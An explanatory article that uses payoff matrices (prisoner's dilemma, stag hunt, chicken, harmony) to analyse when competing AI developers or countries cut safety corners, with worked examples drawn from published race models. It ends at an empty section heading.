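# Payoff matrices for safe and unsafe AI development: prisoner's dilemmas, public goods and coordination games

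## What does a payoff matrix for two AI developers record?

A payoff matrix is a table that lists the choices open to two players and shows what each combination of choices is worth to each player. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Researchers who study competition in artificial intelligence (AI) use these tables to examine the worry that a developer who takes time over safety may lose to one who does not, so that both end up hurrying even though both would rather have been careful. Whether that happens depends on how the payoffs compare.

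The players can be companies or states. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse private companies, while Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries. Either way, each player has two options. A safe developer tests its systems, studies how people might misuse them, and holds back the ones that fail. An unsafe developer skips some of this work and moves faster. The labels describe how a developer works, and an unsafe developer may still be lucky. Both choose without knowing what the other has chosen. If the two developers are alike, four numbers cover every outcome:

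| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Developer is unsafe** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Each entry is the payoff to the developer in the left-hand column. Swapping the roles gives the rival's payoffs, so when one developer gets T, the other gets S. The letters are standard for this kind of game, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

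Each entry is an expected value. The developers choose before anyone knows who will finish first or whether something will go wrong, so an entry averages over those possibilities, weighted by how likely the developer believes they are. A company that underestimates the chance of an accident is therefore playing a different game from the one a better-informed outsider would draw. The entries also reflect the developer's attitudes. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2025) reports simulations in which populations with the same material payoffs but different aversion to losses settled into different games. The entries leave out any harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the developer through lost sales, lawsuits or a bad conscience, so an outcome that is good for both developers can be bad for everyone else.

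### Dominance, equilibrium and trust

Each column of the matrix holds the rival's choice fixed, so a developer compares the two payoffs within each column. Against a safe rival it compares T with R, and against an unsafe rival it compares P with S. If T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, unsafe development yields 8 rather than 6 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0 against an unsafe one. Unsafe is the dominant choice because it yields more whatever the rival does, and safe is dominated. A developer with these payoffs doesn't need to guess the rival's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

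A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. With the same numbers, it is an equilibrium for both developers to be unsafe, because a developer who switched to safe alone would fall from 2 to 0. If both are safe, either can raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by switching to unsafe. If only one is safe, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by switching. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer gets 2 in the only equilibrium, but would get 6 if both were safe.

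If T falls from 8 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, unsafe development still has the higher payoff against an unsafe rival. Against a safe rival, however, safe development now yields 6 and unsafe development 5. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both developers are safe and one in which both are unsafe. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both developers prefer the safe equilibrium, but doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it.

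How much doubt is too much? Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's eyes, that the rival will be safe. Safe is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S and unsafe is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. In a stag hunt the first is larger when

*p* > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/3, so a developer who is only 60% sure that its rival will be safe does better by being unsafe. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the theory of choosing among equilibria, proposed a related test called risk dominance, which identifies the choice with the higher average payoff against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe is risk-dominant when R + S exceeds T + P. In the example, R + S is 6 and T + P is 7, so unsafe is risk-dominant even though both developers would prefer the other equilibrium. If T falls further, to 3, the sums become 6 and 5, safe becomes risk-dominant,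 and the trust threshold drops to 0.4. These calculations depend on the sizes of the payoffs, whereas dominance and equilibrium depend only on their order.

### Five games

The table below gives the five orderings that matter for AI races. The sample payoffs change as little as possible from one game to the next.

| Game | Order, best to worst | Sample T, R, P, S | Standing of safe | Equilibria |
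|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | 8, 6, 2, 0 | Dominated | Both unsafe |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | 5, 6, 2, 0 | Mutual safety is one of two equilibria | Both safe; both unsafe |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | 8, 6, 2, 4 | Best reply to an unsafe rival only; mutual safety is not an equilibrium | One safe and one unsafe, either way round |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | 8, 2, 6, 0 | Dominated | Both unsafe |
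| Harmony | R, T, S, P or R, S, T, P | 5, 6, 2, 4 | Dominant | Both safe |

In chicken, the outcome when both developers are unsafe is so bad that each would rather be safe if it expects the other to be unsafe. But each would most like to be unsafe while the other is safe. With the sample payoffs, safe is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to be safe. Trusting the rival to be safe therefore gives a developer a reason to be unsafe, rather than a reason to be safe as well.

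Deadlock is easy to mistake for a prisoner's dilemma because unsafe development is dominant in both. In deadlock, however, developers prefer mutual unsafety to mutual safety, so they would gain nothing from an agreement to be careful. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use per-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which they identify as deadlock. Their game becomes a dilemma only because risk builds up over the whole race.

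Four unequal payoffs can be ranked in 24 orders, and the table lists only the standard ones. *Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation* (2013) cites a 1966 catalogue by Melvin Guyer and Anatol Rapoport with twelve symmetric two-by-two games. The catalogue has half of 24 because swapping the names of the two choices does not make a new game. With the names fixed, unsafe is dominant in six of the 24 orders. Only one of those six is a prisoner's dilemma, because P is above R in the other five. An argument that the two developers are trapped therefore has to establish both that a developer always gains by choosing unsafe and that R exceeds P.

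When R exceeds P, two numbers determine which game the developers are playing. Mengesha and colleagues subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P, which sets mutual safety at 1 and mutual unsafety at 0. The scaled temptation is then *V* = (T − P)/(R − P), and the scaled sucker's payoff is *U* = (S − P)/(R − P). For the prisoner's dilemma in the table, *V* is 1.5 and *U* is −0.5. If *V* is above 1, a developer gains by being unsafe when its rival is safe. If *U* is below 0, a developer that is safe alone does worse than if both were unsafe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if both conditions hold, chicken if only the first holds, a stag hunt if only the second holds, and harmony if neither holds. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) maps these games using the same four quadrants.

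### Where the entries come from

Modellers can't look up T, R, P and S for a real pair of AI developers, so they construct them from a few factors. One is the prize for being first. Askell and colleagues list what an early lead may bring: patents or secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and priority access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. Another is the speed a developer gains by skipping precautions, which raises its chance of winning the prize. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for instance, an unsafe company advances 1.5 steps per round and a safe one 1.0. Larger prizes and larger speed gains both raise T and lower S.

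Precautions also take money or staff time, keep products off the market, or reduce performance, as when a maker limits the speed of its self-driving cars. These losses lower R and S but don't change T or P.

The last ingredient is the harm from an accident, and who bears it matters as much as its size. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 8, 6, 2 and 0, and suppose that unsafe development by either side brings an expected loss of 3. If the loss falls only on whoever was unsafe, T becomes 5 and P becomes −1, while R and S stay at 6 and 0, and the game becomes harmony. If one unsafe developer is enough to inflict the loss on both, S also falls, to −3, and the game is a stag hunt. A developer facing an unsafe rival then bears the same expected loss whether or not it is safe itself, so the loss gives it no reason to be safe alone. Published models differ on who bears the loss. The two-player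 game in *Humans Are More Diverse* puts the risk on the unsafe company, Abraham and colleagues put it on both countries if either accelerates, and Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, treat personal and collective risk as separate cases.

When the harm is shared, preventing it is a public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. Economists study public goods with a game in which players put money into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and all players share it equally. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of four players and a multiplier of 2. If one player puts in a dollar, each of the four receives fifty cents, so the group gains a dollar but the contributor loses fifty cents. Now suppose two developers each have 10 units to keep or to spend on safety work that benefits both, with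 a multiplier of 1.5. If both contribute, each ends with 15. If neither does, each keeps 10. If only one contributes, it ends with 7.5 and its rival with 17.5. From best to worst, the payoffs are T (17.5), R (15), P (10) and S (7.5), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With a multiplier above 2, each developer would do better by contributing, whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

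### From two colleagues at RAND to AI races

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, set out to test whether people would reach a Nash equilibrium when it paid badly. They had two colleagues play one game a hundred times for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reproduces the matrix, in which the two players had different payoffs. In the notation used for AI races, one player had T = 1, R = ½, P = 0 and S = −1, and the other had T = 2, R = 1, P = ½ and S = −1. Both players' payoffs still follow the order T > R > P > S, which is all a prisoner's dilemma requires.

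Over the hundred plays, the two players would have earned nothing and 50 cents at the Nash equilibrium, or 50 cents and a dollar if they had always cooperated. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction, and *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) suggested supplementing the theory with a "split-the-difference principle". John Nash objected that a hundred plays between the same two people are one long game, in which each can respond to what the other has done. His objection is a good one, and it limits what any single matrix can predict about developers who face each other year after year. The mathematician Albert Tucker later came up with the story of two prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford.

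Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), but replaced the two-way choice with a continuous one. Each of *n* teams picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to every team. Building a working AI is worth 1, and seeing a rival build one is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind which team builds a working AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

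When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so this raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that safety level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, they choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

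A matrix with two rows can make mutual safety look more stable than it would be between developers who can cut corners a little at a time. Suppose the two teams with full enmity could choose only between safety levels of 1 and 0.5. Two fully safe teams would get 0.5 each. A team that dropped to 0.5 against a fully safe rival would win 87.5% of the time, but half its wins would end in disaster, leaving it with about 0.44. Two teams at 0.5 would get 0.25 each, and a fully safe team facing a rival at 0.5 would get 0.125. This is a stag hunt, and full safety on both sides is one of its equilibria. If the teams can make smaller cuts, full safety is no longer an equilibrium, because going from 1 to 0.9 against a fully safe rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 59.5% and the payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. The rival has the same reason to cut, and the two keep undercutting each other until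 both reach 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger falls when capability matters more relative to risk-taking, when enmity falls and, in most situations, when there are fewer teams. They recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Surprisingly, they also find that more information can increase the danger, because a leader that can see a close rival behind it has reason to take risks. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, a one in three chance when each knows only its own, and five in twelve when each knows both.

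This last result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. In that model, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The exception is when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Research is uncertain enough that the 2023 assumption seems the better one, so the 2013 warning about sharing information should carry less weight than the findings on enmity.

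Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI, went back to two options. They accept that responsible development comes in degrees but treat it as a yes-or-no matter. By their definition, a company has developed a system responsibly if most people would find the system's risks tolerable and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. They also assume that companies are motivated only by profit, which they don't believe but adopt as a kind of worst case.

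They argue that customers, courts and regulators ordinarily give companies reasons to make safe products. These pressures keep drug companies from racing to the bottom, even though those companies also want to reach the market early. The pressures are weaker in AI because buyers and regulators have trouble judging how safe a system is, and much of the harm may fall on third parties. A company that spends less on safety moves ahead of its competitors, which gives them a reason to spend less too. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

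They call this a collective action problem, meaning that all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. Because this definition depends on expectations, it covers more than the prisoner's dilemma. It includes a stag hunt in which two developers distrust each other enough to prefer defecting, even though safety is not a dominated strategy for either.

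They derive five things that favour cooperation from the same comparison of expected payoffs that gives the trust threshold: more trust, a higher R, a smaller loss from being the only careful one (a higher S), a lower T and a lower P. In the stag hunt with payoffs 5, 6, 2 and 0, adding one point to R or S, or taking one point from T or P, lowers the trust a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2. The same changes don't help in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 8, 6, 2 and 0, where safe stays dominated and no amount of trust is enough. Anyone proposing a remedy therefore first needs to know which game the developers are in.

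The paper concludes that competition can turn responsible development into a collective action problem, but leaves open whether it will and how severe the problem would be. It suggests correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. None of this requires companies to stop competing on the technology itself. The paper acknowledges that a cooperate-or-defect table doesn't show that a company may neglect safety without deciding to, or that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement. It also argues that the one-shot table tends to be too pessimistic, because repeated dealings give companies a chance to build trust and a reason to fear retaliation.

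They also assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, and acknowledge that this may be wrong. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of starting early. If that held for AI, developers would gain less from speed and be much less tempted to skip precautions.

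## When does a head start make unsafe development the dominant choice?

Abraham and two colleagues at RAND work out exactly how large the advantage of coming first must be for unsafe development to become dominant in a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country picks either a baseline strategy (safe) or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk (unsafe). The countries choose once, at the same time and with the same information, and exactly one of them then builds AGI.

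The country that builds the technology first receives A. The other receives B, a smaller but still positive amount, because a latecomer can adopt the technology too. If both countries make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If they choose differently, the safe one is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country was unsafe, both suffer the harm *c* in full, even when the safe country is first. This harm stands for misuse, loss of control over the AI, or a crisis between great powers.

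### The four payoffs

Each country's payoff is the average of A and B, weighted by its chance of being first, minus *c* where it applies. If both countries are safe, each has an even chance of being first and neither loses *c*, so R is 0.5A + 0.5B. If both are unsafe, their head starts cancel out, so the chances are still even, but each loses *c*. If only one is unsafe, it comes first with probability 1 − *x* and its safe rival with probability *x*, and both countries lose *c*.

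Abraham and colleagues leave the four quantities as symbols. To see the model at work, let A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3, and try two values of *c*:

| Payoff | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (both safe) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| T (unsafe against safe) | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| P (both unsafe) | 0.5A + 0.5B − *c* | 50 | 35 |
| S (safe against unsafe) | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* | 34 | 19 |

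### The threshold

Suppose the rival is safe. By switching from safe to unsafe, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The expected gain from haste is therefore

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

The switch also incurs the cost *c*, so T − R = *g* − *c*. In the example, haste raises the chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of gaining 80 is worth 16.

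If the rival is unsafe, a country that switches to unsafe raises its chance from *x* to one half. This is the same increase as before, so it is again worth *g*. Both countries lose *c* whether or not the country switches, so P − S = *g*.

If *g* exceeds *c*, both differences are positive and unsafe is dominant. Each country still ends up *c* worse off than if both had been safe, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 10, being unsafe gives a country 66 rather than 60 if its rival is safe, and 50 rather than 34 if its rival is unsafe, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. If *c* exceeds *g*, a country does better by matching its rival's choice. With *c* = 25, being safe gives it 60 rather than 51 if its rival is safe, and being unsafe gives it 35 rather than 19 if its rival is unsafe. This is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call by the broader term "coordination game".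 Although their paper's title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, the model produces one only when *c* is less than *g*.

Abraham and colleagues sometimes describe the condition as whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. The relevant benefit is *g*, the part of the advantage of being first that a country can expect to gain by hurrying. In the example, being first is worth 80 more than being second, far more than the loss of 25 from the added risk, yet unsafe development is not dominant. If a safe country had only a 10% chance of beating an unsafe one, *g* would be 32, and the same loss of 25 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. If it had a 45% chance, *g* would be only 4. Unsafe development becomes dominant when this chance, *x*, falls below 0.1875. Two people can therefore agree on how much AGI is worth and how dangerous a hasty version would be, but disagree about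 which game the countries are playing because they disagree about how much time precautions take.

Since *x* and B are both positive, *g* is always less than half of A, so a shared cost larger than half the winner's prize rules out the prisoner's dilemma. If the expected harm from a rushed AGI is comparable to the whole prize, then on these assumptions the countries are in a stag hunt.

The weak point is the assumption that B is positive. A government may regard the rival's victory as a disaster, as teams with high enmity do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If B were −100 in the example, *g* would be 40, and a cost of 25 would no longer deter unsafe development. Much of the argument over whether racing is dominant is about how bad it would be to lose.

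Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that countries racing to artificial superintelligence are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They argue that a race under those conditions makes war between great powers, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy more likely, although the assumptions might seem to favour racing. In the RAND model, a decisive advantage raises *g*, so their argument requires it to raise *c* by more. Abraham and colleagues treat the cost as independent of the prize, and list this among their limitations. A link between the cost and the prize matters only if the two grow at different rates, because doubling A, B and *c* together does not change the game.

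In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) draw up the matrix they think advocates of racing have in mind, a prisoner's dilemma in which they say only the order of the payoffs matters. They dispute this matrix, arguing that racing increases various risks and that its benefits may be smaller than its advocates suppose, which amounts to a higher *c* and a lower *g*. They also argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. That may well be true, but a matrix where both sides choose at once can't represent this, because neither side can react to the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whose dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and suggests that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

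### What an unsafe country ignores

With *c* = 10, a country that is unsafe alone gains 6, while its safe rival loses 26. The rival loses 16 because its chance of winning has fallen and 10 because it shares the harm. If each country also counted the harm to its rival, it would weigh a gain of 16 against a total harm of 20 and would stay safe as long as its rival did. At *c* = 5, it would weigh 16 against 10 and choose to be unsafe. When the harm is small, competition for the prize is therefore enough to sustain the dilemma, even between countries that care about the harm they do to each other.

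Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two influences separately in a model of three AI companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies take 18 months when they compete freely, but would take 69 under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and finds that removing the contest for the prize before removing the other influence closes over 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. The order matters a lot because each influence strengthens the other. On average across the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

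These percentages come from a scenario and are not estimates for real companies. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the companies race as fast as the scenario required. The model's other incentives are too weak to produce that pace, so the contest had to be strong.

### How much trust mutual safety needs

When *c* exceeds *g*, the trust threshold from the previous section takes a very simple form. P − S is *g* and R − T is *c* − *g*, so the required probability that the rival will be safe is

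*p* > *g* / *c*.

A country gains *g* by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does, but it brings about the cost *c* only if the rival develops safely. It should therefore develop safely when *pc* is larger than *g*, where *p* is the probability that its rival will do the same. If the cost is 17, just above the threshold for a stag hunt, the country has to be 94% sure that its rival will develop safely. It has to be 64% sure if the cost is 25, and 40% sure if the cost is 40.

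The required trust falls below one half, and safe becomes risk-dominant, when *c* exceeds 2*g* (32 in the example). With *c* = 40, T = 36, P = 20 and S = 4, so R + S is 64 and T + P is 56, and safe is risk-dominant. With *c* = 25, the sums are 79 and 86, so unsafe is risk-dominant.

Abraham and colleagues don't draw this distinction. They write that once *c* exceeds *g*, "mutual baseline development is as stable as mutual acceleration." That's true in the sense that neither side gains by switching alone. But when *c* is between *g* and 2*g*, it takes a smaller perceived chance of the other side switching to upset mutual safety than to upset mutual unsafety, so anyone who wants a safe outcome would be unwise to rely on mutual safety lasting without support.

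Trust matters much less if the countries choose in turn. Suppose *c* is 25 and the second country can see what the first has chosen. The second country will match that choice, because it prefers 60 to 51 and 35 to 19. The first country therefore gets 60 if it is safe and 35 if it is unsafe, so it will be safe. This only requires *c* to exceed *g*. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, points out the same effect in a related model, where choosing in turn leaves only the best of the equilibria. Choosing in turn doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because the second country would answer safe with unsafe. It also requires a choice that the second country can see and the first can't secretly reverse, which is why proposals for an agreement so often include verification.

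### Why mutual unsafety is always an equilibrium here

The cost *c* doesn't appear in P − S, so a country facing an unsafe rival gains *g* by being unsafe too, however dangerous the race becomes. If *c* is 100, as large as the whole prize for coming first, two unsafe countries expect −40 each, but a country that switched to safe on its own would expect −56. In this model the second unsafe country adds no harm, so staying safe against an unsafe rival doesn't reduce the harm to anyone.

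Polborn gets the same result when developers can choose any degree of caution. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make the technology more powerful. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. If the others have dropped all restrictions, a developer that tightens its own becomes less likely to win and doesn't reduce the chance of a catastrophe. It is therefore always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions, even if they fear catastrophe far more than they want to win. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) describe how firms in markets above a critical size race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

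Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates this situation with two people who rent the two halves of a house that may contain extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but if the materials are there, one lit candle is enough to burn the whole house down. A tenant whose neighbour has already lit one may as well light one too. The AI version concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors. Conitzer gives each developer a benefit of 1 for starting it and assumes, as one extreme, that two such processes are no more dangerous than one. If the expected damage to each developer is 1.5 once either starts, a developer that starts gets −0.5 whatever the other does, and one that holds back alone gets −1.5. Both get 0 if neither starts. This is a stag hunt, like the RAND model with a high cost.

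Conitzer finds the bad equilibrium strange, since one would expect tenants in such a house to leave their candles unlit by default. The best available explanation is that the tenants got used to lighting small, harmless candles and kept expecting each other to light candles when only large ones were left. This seems plausible for AI companies too, which have spent years releasing systems that did limited damage. It also gives some reason for hope, because two parties who reached an equilibrium by habit could in principle agree to leave it.

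### When a second unsafe developer adds harm

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, and that this would change the game. The derivation below extends their model to this case, which they leave for future work. Let *h*₁ be the harm that both developers suffer when exactly one of them is unsafe, and let *h*₂ be the extra harm that both suffer when the other is unsafe too. The original model is the special case where *h*₁ = *c* and *h*₂ = 0.

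Starting from R, a developer that is unsafe alone gains *g* and bears *h*₁, so T = R + *g* − *h*₁. Its safe rival loses *g* and bears the same harm, so S = R − *g* − *h*₁. If both are unsafe, the gains cancel and P = R − *h*₁ − *h*₂. The two comparisons that decide the game are then

T − R = *g* − *h*₁ and P − S = *g* − *h*₂.

A developer with a safe rival compares the gain from haste with *h*₁, and one with an unsafe rival compares it with *h*₂. There are four combinations, and each gives a different game. The payoffs below keep *g* = 16 and R = 60:

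| Condition | Example (*h*₁, *h*₂) | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harms below *g* | 15, 15 | 61, 60, 30, 29 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Only *h*₁ above *g* | 25, 5 | 51, 60, 30, 19 | Stag hunt |
| Only *h*₂ above *g* | 5, 25 | 71, 60, 30, 39 | Chicken |
| Both harms above *g* | 20, 20 | 56, 60, 20, 24 | Harmony |

The total harm when both developers are unsafe is 30 in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken, so this total isn't enough to tell the games apart. Telling them apart also requires knowing how much of that harm arises when only one developer is unsafe.

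The realistic split depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is a flaw that all advanced systems share, or if one disaster would be as bad as two, nearly all the harm comes with the first unsafe developer and *h*₂ is close to zero. If the danger is separate accidents, such as each company's product injuring its own users, the two harms are about equal. *h*₂ is the larger one only when the danger comes from both developers being unsafe at once. For example, two states that have both rushed AI into their armed forces might stumble into a war that neither would have started alone, or an emergency service might cope with one accident but fail at two. In such cases, a developer will choose safe development if it is sure that its rival won't, so each has a reason to appear committed to unsafe development.

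When the harms are exactly equal, a developer makes the same comparison whatever its rival does, so the stag hunt and chicken both disappear and trust no longer matters. Conitzer's other extreme, in which the damage from two self-improvement processes adds up, is an example. If each process does 0.75 of damage, starting one is dominant, and both developers end up with −0.5 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. If each does 1.5, holding back is dominant. Conitzer suspects the right model lies somewhere between harms that add up and harms that don't.

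In a stag hunt, safe is risk-dominant when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 2*g*. The stag hunt in the table falls just short of this, since *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 30 and 2*g* is 32. A developer there needs to be 55% sure that its rival will be safe before safe becomes its better choice.

The same formulas can correct what is probably the least natural assumption in the RAND model, that both countries suffer the harm *c* even if the safe one builds AGI. This assumption makes sense for a crisis between great powers, which the race itself could cause, but not for a loss of control over AGI, because the only AGI in existence would be the carefully built one. Suppose instead that the harm occurs only when the winner was unsafe, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. One unsafe country then causes an expected harm of (1 − *x*)*c*, and a second adds the remaining *xc*. With *x* = 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma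 for *c* below about 23, a stag hunt from there to about 53, and harmony above that. Being safe against an unsafe rival now helps, because there is a 30% chance that the safe country builds AGI first and nobody suffers the harm. If *c* is high enough, that chance is worth more than the head start, and mutual unsafety is no longer an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern with a different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger to both depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. When the risk is high, restraint remains an equilibrium but racing at all times does not, because a firm in the lead can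 gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. Its pause makes both firms safer until the rival catches up. Whether one developer's restraint is futile therefore depends on whether that developer is creating the danger, and a leader usually has more reason to slow down than a follower.

### Assumptions that would change the game

Abraham and colleagues list several limitations that have definite effects on the matrix. The country that comes second may do better than the winner. Hurrying may also fail to help, because a rushed programme could cause minor accidents and turn the public against it, letting the careful rival arrive first. If either is true, *g* is negative and safe is dominant. For instance, if *x* is 0.6, and A, B and the cost of 10 are as before, a country facing a safe rival gets 60 for being safe and 42 for being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it gets 58 for being safe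 and 50 for being unsafe.

If both are true, *g* is positive again, because haste now helps a country come second, which is the position it wants. The appendix to the RAND paper wrongly gives this combination as one route to chicken and also connects it with harmony. A positive *g* and a positive *c* can produce only a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Chicken requires *g* to be above *c* and below zero, which is impossible when the cost *c* is positive. The appendix's other route to chicken requires a negative cost, which Abraham and colleagues themselves consider implausible.

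Coming second may be an advantage. The RAND paper cites *The smart second mover* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo, 2025), an essay that advises Europe against joining the race. It argues that the value of AI may end up with hardware makers or with the firms that use AI, which would bring A and B closer together. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models advantages to both moving first and moving second. A firm that releases early gains customers who find it costly to leave and user data that improves its product. But its release also shows the rival whether the technology is safe, especially if the two firms' systems are built alike, so each firm has a reason to let the other go first. In this model, competition can make firms release too early or wait too long, and waiting too long becomes the typical failure as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. The RAND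 matrix can't represent this kind of waiting, because neither country learns anything from the other.

The two countries may also differ, either because one can shift more of the harm onto others or because they disagree about how large it is. If even one country's estimate is low enough, the stag hunt loses its safe equilibrium. Suppose one country puts the harm at 10, the other puts it at 25, and each knows the other's view. The first will be unsafe whatever the second does. The second would match a safe rival, but against an unsafe one it gets 35 from being unsafe and only 19 from being safe. So mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium, even though the second country doesn't want to race. An agreed assessment of the risk would therefore help a lot, provided it was high enough to put both countries above the threshold.

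Abraham and colleagues also assume that AGI is certain to arrive, which fixes the total prize. One country gets A and the other gets B in every cell of the matrix, so haste can only move value from one to the other, and mutual haste is pure waste. Uncertainty would not change the game if the probability of AGI arriving were the same whatever the countries did. With a probability of one half, for example, *g* and *c* would both be halved.

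Conitzer's developers, in contrast, create a new benefit by going ahead. If each process does 0.25 of damage and the damage adds up, two developers that both go ahead get 0.5 each, compared with 0 if neither does, so the game is a deadlock. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, Conitzer's payoffs give deadlock when the damage is below 1 and a stag hunt when it is above 1, but never a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect haste to bring cures and growth that would otherwise come much later, or never, are in effect disputing that the total prize is fixed. The RAND matrix can't settle that dispute because it assumes a fixed prize.

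The remaining limitations concern private information, having more than two competitors, and treating building AGI and spreading its use as a single prize. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on putting them to use. If so, the two countries are competing for partly different prizes, and a symmetric matrix would overstate what each can take from the other by hurrying. Their paper then considers a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In that version, the returns earned along the way also affect whether mutual safety can last.

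## Does a shared risk of catastrophe make mutual safety an equilibrium?

In the RAND model, one of the two countries always builds AGI, so even two safe countries compete for the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026) lets both sides choose not to build. Papenhausen, a philosophy lecturer, posted the essay on the forum LessWrong to answer a common argument against a halt, that everyone might like to stop but the other side will build if we don't. In the essay's matrix, safe means pausing and unsafe means building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than any human.

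### The win, lose and doom matrix

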